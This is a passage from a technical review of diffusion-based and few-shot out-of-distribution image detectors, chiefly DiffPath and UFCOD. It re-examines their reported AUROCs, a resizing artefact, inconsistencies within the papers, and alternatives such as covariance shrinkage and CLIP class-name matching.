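The paper's own example takes two normal distributions, centred at a₀ and a₁, with the same spread in every direction. With a suitable noise schedule and a separate model for each distribution, points from the first move at velocity −a₀e^(−t) and points from the second at −a₁e^(−t). The rate of change and the curvature both have size ‖a₀‖e^(−t) for the first and ‖a₁‖e^(−t) for the second, so at any time t they depend only on how far each centre is from the origin. Heng and colleagues conclude that the statistics separate the distributions better as the centres move apart. This is true if one centre moves away from the origin while the other stays put, but centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) are six units apart and give identical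 statistics.

DiffPath also uses one model for both distributions. If that model learned from a third normal distribution with centre m, its predictions along the path from x₀ work out as

ε_t = σ_t · (x₀ − m).

The squared predictions then measure how far the input lies from the centre of the base distribution. Suppose that centre is (0, 0), the familiar data are centred at (3, 0) and the unfamiliar data at (0, 3). The two groups barely overlap, and a detector working on the points themselves could reach an AUROC of 0.999. DiffPath would score 0.5, because swapping the two coordinates doesn't change its six sums. If the unfamiliar data were centred at (10, 0), DiffPath would separate the two groups easily.

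The example suggests that DiffPath will work when familiar and unfamiliar images relate differently to the base distribution, which is not quite the same as differing from each other. But photographs do not follow a normal distribution, and a real network's predictions depend on how the pixels are arranged.

### Results on twelve dataset pairs

DiffPath averaged an AUROC of 0.931 over twelve dataset pairs with one model trained on the faces in CelebA. MSMA, an earlier method based on the size of the score function at several noise levels, averaged 0.945 but needed a separate model for each familiar dataset. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DiffPath reached 0.910 with the same CelebA model, while flagging images with low density under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave 0.091, in line with the failures of density described earlier.

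The base distribution made a large difference. In the table, each familiar dataset's column averages the AUROC over four unfamiliar ones.

| Base distribution | CIFAR-10 familiar | SVHN familiar | CelebA familiar | All twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.830 | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.724 | 0.969 | 0.866 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet | 0.695 | 0.958 | 0.899 | 0.850 |
| SVHN | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.853 | 0.838 |
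| None (untrained network) | 0.403 | 0.605 | 0.495 | 0.501 |

The untrained network's results on individual pairs ranged from 0.31 to 0.69, although their average was about what guessing would give. Random weights still respond differently to different datasets, but not in a useful way.

Much of CelebA's lead comes from the choice of test pairs, since six of the twelve include CelebA as either the familiar or the unfamiliar set. On the other six, the model trained on CelebA averaged 0.883 and the ImageNet model 0.857. The effect is clearest when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set and CelebA the unfamiliar one. There the CelebA model scored 0.897, while the models trained on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10 itself all scored between 0.48 and 0.51. The model therefore benefited from training on the unfamiliar set, which an operator can't choose to do without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look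 like.

The number of steps matters less. The average AUROC was 0.929 with five steps, 0.931 with ten and 0.910 with fifty. More steps should trace the path more accurately, so the drop at fifty counts slightly against the geometric explanation. The drop was larger with SVHN familiar and CIFAR-10 unfamiliar, from 0.955 with five steps to 0.853 with fifty.

DiffPath-1D averaged 0.822 with the face-trained model and 0.806 with the ImageNet model. It beat the six-number version on some pairs, including CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it reached 0.965 with the ImageNet model.

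### The resizing artefact

The ImageNet model first appeared to do much better, with an average of 0.942 instead of 0.850. But it takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32, have to be enlarged, and this blurs them. CelebA images are larger than 64 by 64 and stay sharp when shrunk. The detector could therefore tell faces from CIFAR-10 photographs by sharpness alone.

Heng and colleagues corrected this by shrinking the higher-resolution images to the resolution of the other dataset, then enlarging both. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502, so the near-perfect result came entirely from blur. CIFAR-10 against Textures fell from 0.999 to 0.841, and CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.998 to 0.807. Results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CIFAR-100 didn't change, because all three datasets have the same resolution.

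The correction requires knowing the original resolution of both datasets. An operator who receives images from unknown sources would have to shrink every image to the lowest resolution they expect, losing detail that might have revealed an unfamiliar input.

### Near-OOD inputs

DiffPath is weak on near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the face-trained model scored 0.590, and even a model trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.604. In a standard test that averages results on CIFAR-100 and another set of varied photographs, the ImageNet model scored 0.607, while nearest neighbours in the features of a trained classifier scored 0.907. Heng and colleagues suggest that a network has to learn fine distinctions between classes to classify images, but not to model images as a whole. DiffPath does have the advantage of needing no class labels.

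They also report that DiffPath did surprisingly well at near-OOD detection. With a reduced version of ImageNet as the familiar data, it averaged 0.845 on two collections of new classes, higher than the classifier-based detectors they compared it with.

A later test casts doubt on the 0.845 figure. In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of DiffPath with an ImageNet model at the same resolution, on two datasets with the same names as before. It scored 0.587 on one and 0.505 on the other. The two tests may have used different familiar images, because Heng and colleagues treat two reduced versions of ImageNet as one dataset. The detectors also differed, so it is unclear which result is closer to the truth, but 0.845 needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

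### Later tests and successors

Rouzoumka and colleagues also repeated the twelve pairs, with two types of diffusion model and two base distributions. DiffPath's average AUROC was between 0.776 and 0.829, well below the published 0.931. Their version of DiffPath reduces the predictions at each noise level to a single average before computing statistics, and it fits a simpler density, so this isn't an exact replication. They were also testing a rival method of their own.

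Scores fell most where the original results had looked strongest. With the better-performing type of model, trained on faces, the average fell from 0.999 to 0.827 when faces were the in-distribution data, but only from 0.963 to 0.952 when house numbers were. The score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to 0.952. The claim that a model trained on faces can separate photographs from house numbers therefore holds up well.

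Their own method reads the network's internal activations instead of its predictions. It adds a little noise to the image, runs the network once, and takes the average and spread of each channel in one early and one late part of the network. The score measures how far these values lie from their averages on familiar images, relative to how much they normally vary. With face-trained models, it averaged 0.908 and 0.928 on the twelve pairs, which suggests that the final prediction discards useful information. With heavy noise, it did no better than guessing.

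In a separate comparison, Rouzoumka and colleagues report an average of 0.962 for their method with an ImageNet model, with scores of 0.994 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA and 0.996 for CIFAR-10 against Textures. These are very close to DiffPath's scores before Heng and colleagues corrected the resizing, so they may reflect the same resizing artefact.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, used a face-trained model and the corrected resizing, but replaced the path with a ratio at just two noise levels:

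T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x),

where s is the score function and κ measures how sharply the log-density curves around x. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in d dimensions, this equals ‖x‖² / (dσ²). It is close to 1 on the typical shell, 0 at the densest point and above 1 outside the shell. The ratio isn't so neatly scaled for real images, so the method fits a density to its values on familiar data, much as DiffPath does. Its evaluations don't depend on one another and can run in parallel, unlike the steps of a path.

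On the nine pairs without Textures, SCOPED averaged 0.892, slightly below DiffPath's published 0.918. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it scored 0.477, worse than guessing. Choosing the best noise level for each pair would have raised that score to 0.768, but the choice requires unfamiliar examples. Barkley and colleagues say that DiffPath's settings came from a search on OOD benchmarks, whereas SCOPED's came from familiar data alone. If so, part of DiffPath's lead comes from information that an operator wouldn't have.

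Barkley and colleagues reuse DiffPath's published figures in this comparison, and the figures in Li and colleagues' tests of UFCOD match them to the last digit, so neither comparison is a second measurement of DiffPath.

### Medical images

Heng and colleagues warned that models trained on everyday images might not suit medical ones. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, using a five-step method related to DiffPath at 128 by 128 pixels. For near-OOD tests, they split each dataset by class, such as healthy and diseased, and treated one part as unfamiliar. Both parts come from the same collection, so differences in resizing are unlikely to explain the results.

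| Base distribution | Near-OOD AUROC, blood cells | Near-OOD AUROC, chest X-rays for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.597 | 0.456 |
| Blood cells | 0.886 | 0.738 |
| Tissue slides | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| All colour medical datasets together | 0.775 | not tested |
| All grey medical datasets together | not tested | 0.597 |

A single medical model can serve more than one medical domain. The model trained on tissue slides even did slightly better on blood cells than the one trained on blood cells. The near-OOD results are also much better than DiffPath's on CIFAR-10, although telling diseased from healthy samples may be easier than telling one set of everyday objects from another.

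Choosing the base distribution is still difficult. Abdi and colleagues recommend a large, consistent dataset from the same broad field, and suggest that mixing datasets flattens the differences in curvature that reveal unfamiliar images. But the best dataset can be hard to predict, as coloured tissue slides worked better for grey chest X-rays than a mixture of grey medical images did. More variety doesn't reliably help outside medicine either. In Barkley and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, the most varied training data consistently gave weaker detectors for two of the three robots.

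Training a new model is worthwhile only with a lot of familiar data. On blood cells, models trained on fewer than about 10,000 healthy images did worse than the one trained on about 90,000 tissue slides. Some fields have no ready-made model to reuse, so *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) had to train diffusion models from scratch on the familiar examples to test DiffPath on specialised scientific data. DiffPath reached an AUROC of 0.993 on one task, but this required the extra training that a shared model is supposed to avoid.

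## Can about a hundred examples set up a detector in a new domain?

DiffPath needs only one diffusion model, but it needs a full training set from every new domain. UFCOD, the method by Li and colleagues, replaces DiffPath's density with distances to a set of 80 to 150 familiar images. Its average AUROC over the same twelve dataset pairs is 0.937, compared with 0.931 for DiffPath. So about a hundred examples seem to be enough to match DiffPath, at least if they are well chosen. There is much weaker evidence that UFCOD beats other methods or that its theory explains the results.

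### One image from start to finish

UFCOD reduces each image to two numbers. The frozen model predicts the noise at ten noise levels, and each prediction ε_t has one value per pixel value. The two numbers are

path energy: f₁ = Σ ‖ε_t‖²,

dynamics energy: f₂ = Σ ‖ε_{t+1} − ε_t‖².

The first measures how large the predictions are, and the second measures how much they change from one noise level to the next. Apart from scaling, they are the two sums of squares among DiffPath's six numbers.

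For example, suppose an image has only two pixel values and the model predicts (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1) at three noise levels. The squared lengths of these predictions are 2, 1 and 1, which sum to a path energy of 4. The changes between consecutive predictions are (0, −1) and (−1, −1), whose squared lengths, 1 and 2, sum to a dynamics energy of 3. The two energies are the image's coordinates, (4, 3).

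The detector compares this point with the reference set. Suppose the three nearest references are (4, 2), (2, 3) and (7, 3), at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the others are too far away to matter. With a temperature of 0.5, the soft minimum of the distances is

s = −0.5 · ln(e⁻² + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.93.

This is just below the distance to the nearest reference, which supplies 87% of the sum. In the experiments, the calculation uses the ten nearest references.

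The last step converts s to a z-score. If familiar images have an average score of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, this image's score of 0.93 becomes (0.93 − 0.4) / 0.2 ≈ 2.6. The conversion doesn't change the ranking of images within a domain, so it doesn't affect that domain's AUROC. Li and colleagues include it so that one threshold can work for every domain, although domains with the same average and spread can still have different false-alarm rates.

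The UFCOD paper describes two different ways to compute the predictions. The main text computes them along a DDIM path, as DiffPath does, but the implementation notes add the same random noise to the image at ten levels and evaluate each level separately. These methods give different features, so anyone rebuilding UFCOD from the paper alone has to guess which to use. The README of *UFCOD*, the code that accompanies the paper, specifies ten DDIM steps.

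The other detail is how the features were scaled, which the paper doesn't describe. Accurate predictions of standard normal noise have squared values that average 1, so ten predictions for a 32 by 32 colour image should have a path energy of around 30,000. The published averages are about 4 to 6, so the features must have been rescaled. The temperature of 0.5 only makes sense relative to the rescaled values.

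### Choosing the references

Li and colleagues choose the references from a pool of familiar images by facility location, which selects the set that minimises the average distance from an image in the pool to its nearest reference.

Suppose the pool contains 100 images, each described by a single number, with 50 at 0, 49 at 2 and one outlier at 10, and the operator wants two references. If the references are at 0 and 2, the distances from each image to its nearest reference add up to 8, all of it from the outlier. If they are at 0 and 10, the 49 images at 2 are each a distance of 2 away, for a total of 98. Facility location therefore chooses 0 and 2. K-center greedy, a common alternative, repeatedly adds the image farthest from those already chosen, so if it starts at 0, it picks the outlier next.

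This difference affects detection. With SVHN as the familiar data, facility location gave an average AUROC of 0.953 and K-center greedy gave 0.804. Random selection gave 0.944, so most of the gap comes from K-center greedy doing badly. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the familiar data, facility location scored 0.878, random selection 0.868, and three other selection methods between 0.865 and 0.873.

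Facility location selects examples from a pool, and Li and colleagues don't say how large theirs was. The README example selects 100 from a set of training images of unstated size. If the pool was the whole CIFAR-10 training set, UFCOD processed 50,000 images to select the 150 it kept. That would be quite practical, taking about 83 minutes at the reported 0.1 seconds per image, but it would show that the method needs few stored examples, not that it can be set up from few examples.

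An operator who has only a hundred images has to use all of them, which is closer to random selection than to choosing the best hundred from a larger set. The small gap between random selection and facility location suggests that this would lower AUROC by about one percentage point on average, though an unlucky sample could lower it more. Li and colleagues say that they repeated each experiment with five random seeds and that they report standard deviations, but their tables don't include any, so we can't tell how much results vary between samples.

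They also vary the number of references, using 150 for CIFAR-10, 100 for SVHN and 80 for CelebA. Their rule gives fewer references to datasets with more training images, but they don't explain why a larger dataset should need fewer. The rule doesn't help in a new domain where only a hundred images are available.

Performance rises quickly between 10 and 100 references and then levels off. Li and colleagues say that 100 references achieve 97% of "full-data performance". If this refers to the headline average AUROC, using all the data would raise it to about 0.966 and cut the share of image pairs that the detector ranks wrongly by nearly half, from 6.3% to 3.4%.

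### Where the 0.937 comes from

The frozen model was trained on CelebA, and six of the twelve pairs include CelebA. The table separates those pairs from the rest, using the AUROCs that Li and colleagues report for both methods.

| Dataset pairs | UFCOD | DiffPath |
|---|---|---|
| Faces familiar (4 pairs) | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Faces unfamiliar (2 pairs) | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| No faces (6 pairs) | 0.883 | 0.883 |
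| All 12 pairs | 0.937 | 0.931 |

UFCOD's lead over DiffPath comes from the two pairs in which the unfamiliar images are faces. Most of it comes from CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where UFCOD scores 0.965 and DiffPath 0.897. Training the frozen model on CelebA, the unfamiliar set, probably helped UFCOD on that pair, as it probably helped DiffPath.

On the six pairs without faces, the two methods tie, which is a good result for UFCOD because DiffPath used the full training sets. According to the README, UFCOD uses DiffPath's own face-trained network, so differences between networks can't have affected the comparison. But UFCOD also uses different features and a different scoring rule, so the tie doesn't isolate the effect of using less data.

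UFCOD's scores vary widely around their average of 0.883. With house numbers as the familiar data, it scores between 0.969 and 0.974 on all three pairs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it scores 0.951 against house numbers, 0.883 against textures and 0.547 against CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the last result is a serious weakness. They suggest that the two energies capture coarse differences, such as those between faces and digits, but miss finer ones between similar photographs. More references would probably not help much, because DiffPath is also weak on this pair with the full training set, so the failure seems to come from the features. Li and colleagues recommend UFCOD for domains where unfamiliar inputs clearly differ in kind from familiar ones. When the differences are subtler, they suggest adding other methods or training on the domain.

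The twelve pairs are also a narrow test of whether the method works in any new domain. They include only two familiar datasets that are new to the frozen model, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and every image is 32 by 32 pixels. Li and colleagues say higher resolutions still need testing.

### How the other methods came to score so badly

DiffPath is the only competitor that comes close to UFCOD in the comparison by Li and colleagues. The other seven have average AUROCs between 0.479 and 0.594 in the main table, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For that table, these seven were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on all twelve pairs, including the eight in which the familiar data are house numbers or faces. Two further tables report the same tests after training on SVHN and on CelebA.

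This shows that the detectors don't transfer to new domains without retraining. But people wouldn't normally use them this way, since each was designed to learn from the familiar data. A fairer test of how much accuracy UFCOD loses by using few examples would train each detector on the data it has to treat as familiar. Each of the three tables includes those results, in the four pairs where the training data and the familiar data match.

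The table below shows their averages beside the figures from the DiffPath paper, for which Heng and colleagues trained a separate model for each familiar dataset. MSMA uses the size of the score function, LMD hides part of an image and has a diffusion model fill it in, and DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image and reconstructs it.

| Detector | Li and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10 only | Li and colleagues, trained on the familiar data | Heng and colleagues, trained on the familiar data |
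|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 0.483 | 0.399 | 0.945 |
| LMD | 0.594 | 0.653 | 0.865 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.532 | 0.639 | 0.746 |
| Low density | 0.580 | 0.706 | 0.689 |

Training on the right domain explains only part of the gap. MSMA does worse than guessing in the tests by Li and colleagues even when its training data match the familiar data, and reversing its rankings would raise its average to only 0.601. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, LMD scores 0.046 in their tests and 0.992 in those by Heng and colleagues. Low density gives similar averages in both papers, so the test images probably don't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that something went wrong when Li and colleagues reran MSMA and LMD.

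UFCOD therefore has no clear lead over the best methods trained for each domain. MSMA's 0.945 is slightly above UFCOD's 0.937, though the two figures come from different laboratories. UFCOD is still useful to an operator who has only a hundred images, too few to train a diffusion model, because it is almost as accurate and doesn't need a new model for each domain.

Li and colleagues give one more example of other detectors transferring badly, but it has little to do with changing domains. It shows the familiar tendency of density models to assign higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN. DoS, which looks for atypical statistics of a density model, scores 0.955 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 but 0.040 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to moving between domains and say the first score comes from a model trained on SVHN. In their tables, though, both scores belong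 to the model trained on CIFAR-10, and the low one comes from testing that model on its own domain. The model trained on SVHN reaches 0.999.

### Two features or six

Li and colleagues argue that UFCOD works because it measures geometry instead of density. To test this, they applied four scoring rules to features from the same diffusion model and averaged the AUROC over four dataset pairs.

| Scoring rule | Number of features | Average AUROC |
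|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture ("density") | 6 | 0.839 |
| Nearest neighbours ("geometry") | 6 | 0.837 |
| Mahalanobis distance ("geometry") | 6 | 0.845 |
| Soft minimum ("geometry") | 2 | 0.869 |

The reported average is 0.850 for the three geometric rules and 0.839 for density. But one of the three, the soft minimum, uses the two energies, while the other rules use all six of DiffPath's numbers. The two geometric rules that use the same six features as density average 0.841, almost the same as density. All four rules amount to density estimates on the features, so there is no obvious reason to expect a large difference.

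The choice of features matters more. In a separate test on the eight pairs with CIFAR-10 or SVHN as the familiar data, UFCOD averaged 0.908 with the two sums of squares and 0.874 with all six features. It averaged only 0.606 with the two plain sums and 0.655 with the two sums of cubes. Features that carry little information add noise to every distance, which probably hurts the detector. The paper doesn't report results for a Gaussian mixture fitted to the two sums of squares. If that also reached about 0.87 on the four pairs, the advantage would come entirely from the features.

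The scoring rule has a smaller effect. Replacing an unweighted distance with the soft minimum raised the average AUROC from 0.878 to 0.893. Varying the temperature between 0.1 and 20 changed performance by less than 5%, so an operator probably wouldn't have to tune it. Weighting by estimated density and comparing local densities both did slightly worse than the unweighted distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to having too few references to estimate local density reliably.

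They also say they prove sums of squares to be optimal for few-shot detection, using the Cramér-Rao bound, a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate a parameter from noisy data. Their theory section and proof sketches contain no such derivation, and it is hard to see how one could work in general, because the best feature depends on what the unfamiliar images look like.

UFCOD discards the sign in both of its features, so, like DiffPath-1D, it probably couldn't tell CIFAR-10 images from their photographic negatives. Dropping the other four features may also slightly hurt near-OOD detection. In the four-rule comparison, the soft minimum scored 0.558 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, while the other three rules scored between 0.586 and 0.593.

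The experiment supports using two features on these benchmarks. But Li and colleagues compared feature sets on the same dataset pairs they used for their main results, and they don't report holding out any pairs for choosing between designs, so the gain on new domains could be smaller.

### Does low energy mean familiar?

According to the theory behind UFCOD, familiar images have low energy because the model's predictions are accurate for images like those it was trained on, which makes their paths smooth. On other images, the predictions are supposed to be unreliable and fluctuate, which raises both energies. By the main theorem, the expected path energy is of order d · T for familiar images and (d + Δ²/σ²) · T for unfamiliar ones, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the familiar images lie, T is the number of noise levels, Δ is the distance from an unfamiliar image to that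 surface, and σ is the noise scale.

This argument has three problems. First, the theorem assumes that the model was trained on the familiar data. In the cross-domain task, the model was trained only on faces, so the familiar CIFAR-10 photographs are outside its training data, as are the house numbers it should flag. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which of the two should have higher energy.

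Second, the two expressions are upper limits on how energy grows, so a higher limit for unfamiliar images doesn't establish that their energy is higher. The proof sketch fills this gap with the assertion that unreliable predictions are larger.

Third, low energy doesn't show that a network is accurate. A network that always predicted zero would give every image zero energy, but its predictions would be useless. If the same noise is added to an image at every level, a perfect network predicts that noise each time, so the dynamics energy is zero but the path energy is as large as the noise.

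The published measurements also contradict the prediction that faces should have the lowest energy because the model was trained on them. Faces have the highest energy on both measures.

| Dataset | Path energy, mean (standard deviation) | Dynamics energy, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.62 (2.31) | 2.78 (1.12) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.21 (1.82) | 2.15 (0.94) |
| SVHN | 3.87 (1.24) | 1.89 (0.67) |

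UFCOD can still work when the prediction is wrong because it uses references to estimate the normal energies in a domain and flags departures in either direction, so familiar energy doesn't have to be low. Suppose familiar images have an average path energy of 6 and unfamiliar images an average of 4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Flagging high energy would give an AUROC of about 0.002, while flagging distance from the familiar average would give about 0.995.

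DiffPath and the method of Barkley and colleagues also flag departures in either direction. These detectors only need familiar and unfamiliar images to have different values.

That explains how the method could work, but the means and standard deviations in the table are hard to reconcile with the reported AUROCs. House numbers have nearly the same average energies as CIFAR-10 photographs and vary less. If the two energies were uncorrelated and normally distributed, house numbers would usually lie closer to the average photograph than the photographs do. Measuring distance in standard deviations from the CIFAR-10 average would then give an AUROC of about 0.35, but UFCOD's reported score is 0.951. For faces against house numbers, the same calculation gives 0.52, but the reported score rounds to 1.

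The energies may be far from normal, or the table may describe features computed differently from those in the main experiments. Li and colleagues present the table as support for their assumption that familiar images form a compact cluster and unfamiliar images lie outside it. But for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the table fits the opposite arrangement better.

### Figures that disagree

Several figures in the discussion by Li and colleagues don't match their results tables.

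| Result for UFCOD | In the discussion | In the results tables |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against Textures | 0.954 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.774 | 0.547 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.881 | 0.951 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.973 |
| Pairs on which UFCOD does best | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12, and a tie |

Some of these differences change the conclusions. Li and colleagues say that UFCOD is particularly good at detecting textures because its 0.954 beats DiffPath's 0.923, but the tables give UFCOD 0.883, which is lower than DiffPath's score. On CIFAR-100, an AUROC of 0.774 would be an advance for this type of detector, but 0.547 is barely better than guessing. The 0.547 figure is more credible because Li and colleagues repeat it when discussing the method's limits, and the four-rule comparison gives a similar 0.558.

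The raw detector scores don't fit the published formula either. The reported average for familiar SVHN images is −2.45, but with 100 references and a temperature T of 0.5, the formula can't give a score below −2.30. This is because the sum inside the soft minimum can't exceed the number of references, n, so the score can't be lower than −T · ln n. Using only the ten nearest references raises that limit to −1.15.

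The code reverses the sign of the score so that more familiar images get higher values, which makes a negative average possible. But the average familiar image would then lie at least 2.45 from its nearest reference, which is implausibly far when the two energies have standard deviations of only 1.24 and 0.67. The experiments may therefore have used a different scoring formula or different feature scaling from those in the paper.

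The README gives an earlier title for the paper, so some of the mismatched figures could be left over from previous versions. The third version, dated 13 May 2026, still contains them. None of this shows that the main result is wrong, and DiffPath's similar results with the same network make it fairly plausible. But nobody seems to have replicated UFCOD independently. Rouzoumka and colleagues' adapted version of DiffPath fell well short of the published average, and UFCOD uses the same kind of features, so it could also lose several points when someone else tests it.

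## What other methods work from a few examples?

UFCOD reduces each image to two numbers, which a hundred examples can cover reasonably well. Most networks represent an image with hundreds of features, so a detector that uses them all has fewer examples than features. Other few-shot methods either simplify what they estimate from the examples or use something besides the examples, such as class names, labels or training on other tasks.

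### Estimating a covariance matrix from a hundred examples

The Mahalanobis detector needs the covariance matrix of the familiar features, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. With 768 features, a common number, the matrix has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries. A hundred examples vary around their mean in at most 99 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 669, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

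The estimates in the 99 directions are also wrong. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of the 768 directions. The sample's total variance is also about 768, but it all falls in 99 directions, so the average estimate there is about 7.8. In *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf (2012) explain that, in general, when there are many features relative to examples, the largest estimated variances are too high and the smallest too low.

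One workaround is the pseudoinverse, which ignores directions with no estimated variance. This can hide obvious deviations. Suppose three familiar examples have features (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a new input is at (0, 4). The new input is well off the line through the examples, but its deviation from their mean, (2, 2), is entirely in the ignored direction, so its distance is 0, the same as for an input at the mean.

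In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured how much worse out-of-domain chatbot requests are detected when the covariance is estimated from few examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five labelled examples of each type of request. The AUROC was 0.850 when they estimated the covariance from 60 examples and 0.989 from about 30,000. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

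Shrinkage is a better repair. It mixes the estimated covariance Σ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α · v · I,

where v is the average estimated variance, I is the identity matrix and α sets the mixture. With α = 0.1, the input at (0, 4) gets a squared distance of 120. An input at (4, 4), equally far from the mean but on the line, gets about 6. An earlier method by Ledoit and Wolf chooses α from the data, to minimise the expected squared error in the covariance. A cruder repair keeps each feature's variance and sets all correlations to zero.

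Talur and colleagues compared these repairs using five examples of each type of request. The last column uses the classifier's highest class probability instead of a distance.

| Examples | Ordinary covariance | Variances only | Shrinkage (α = 0.1) | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
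| 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.941 |

Either repair helps a great deal with small samples. The choice between them hardly matters, because their results differ by much less than the variation between random samples, which had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in the first three rows. With 60 examples, shrinkage recovers about two thirds of the performance lost to the small sample. But the lead over plain classifier confidence is only one or two points. All of these detectors also use a network fine-tuned on labelled examples, so the results may not carry over to a frozen network and unlabelled images.

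Shrinkage also can't recover information that the sample lacks. With a hundred examples, it gives the same variance to all 669 unseen directions, so the detector measures ordinary distance in those directions. *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* (2013) notes that this kind of shrinkage works well when features greatly outnumber examples or when the true variances are similar. Features do greatly outnumber examples here, but the true variances of network features usually aren't similar.

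Another option is to use fewer directions. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) keeps only the directions in which the familiar classes vary most, enough to account for 95% or 99% of the variance within classes. It tests three CLIP-type models on four familiar datasets. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the near-OOD AUROC was 0.832 for the ordinary Mahalanobis detector and 0.843 for the reduced one. However, the reduced detector cannot detect deviations in the discarded directions, which are the ones ViM relies on.

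A detector can also avoid covariance by measuring straight-line or cosine distance to class averages or to the nearest example, which treats every direction as equally important. In Bolluyt and Comaniciu's tests, straight-line distance to the nearest class average scored 0.715, about 12 points below the Mahalanobis detector. But they used full labelled training sets and left few-shot detection to future work. With a hundred examples, the covariance would be much less accurate and the gap would probably be smaller.

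### What the alternatives require

The main alternatives ask for different things from the operator. None needs examples of the unfamiliar inputs in the new domain.

| Method | Familiar images | Class names | Labels | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching to class names | None | Yes | No | No |
| Prompt learning | One or more per class | Yes | Yes | Yes, of the prompt only |
| Few-shot open-set recognition | A few per class | No | Yes | Yes, on many other small tasks |
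| Nearest neighbours in general-purpose features | One or more | No | No | No |

### Matching images to class names

CLIP learned from 400 million images and captions to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, use this to build a detector from a list of class names. Their method, maximum concept matching (MCM), has four steps:

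1. Put each familiar class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog" and compute its text vector.
2. Compute the cosine similarity sᵢ between the new image's vector and each text vector.
3. Convert the similarities into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ), with temperature τ = 1.
4. Flag the image if the highest probability is low.

Suppose the familiar classes are dogs, cats and horses. A photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to these classes, so its highest probability is 0.356. An unfamiliar image has similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29, so its highest probability is 0.336, barely above the minimum of one third. Both images match "dog" equally well, but the photograph of the dog matches the other classes less well. Converting similarities to probabilities helps most when there are many classes. With ImageNet's thousand classes as the familiar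 data, it raised the average AUROC from 0.836 to 0.908.

MCM is easy to move to a new domain because the operator only has to change the list of class names. With birds, cars, food or pets as the familiar data, its average AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.999. The unfamiliar images were scenes, textures, and wild plants and animals, so most of these tests are far-OOD. CLIP's training data presumably also included many captioned images of cars and pets, so the car and pet tests are new tasks within domains that its training already covered.

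Ming and colleagues also tested similar classes, such as dogs and wolves. The AUROC was 0.987 with ten familiar classes and twenty unfamiliar ones, and 0.981 with the roles reversed. These are excellent near-OOD results, but the class lists are short and the names are common words.

*COOkeD* (2025) later ran harder tests and found a wide gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results for every CLIP-based method tested. Increasing the number of familiar ImageNet classes from 200 to 1,000 lowered near-OOD AUROC by more than 10 points, although the unfamiliar images were the same. When the familiar data were textures, no existing method exceeded 0.70 AUROC on near-OOD inputs. NegLabel, which adds names of things outside the familiar classes, often did worse than MCM on such unusual domains.

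Classifying images by matching them to class names can fail completely in specialised domains. Bolluyt and Comaniciu used CLIP-type models to sort tissue images into dividing cells, look-alike cells and background. Matching to names was at most 31% accurate, below the 33% expected from guessing at random. Mahalanobis distance on the same models' image features still gave near-OOD AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.88, so the features evidently contained useful information that matching to names missed.

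The reverse happened on ImageNet. Ming and colleagues compared MCM with Mahalanobis distance using the same image encoder and the same unfamiliar images. MCM scored 0.908 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.731. So class names can be more useful than a very large number of example images, provided the model has learned what the names mean.

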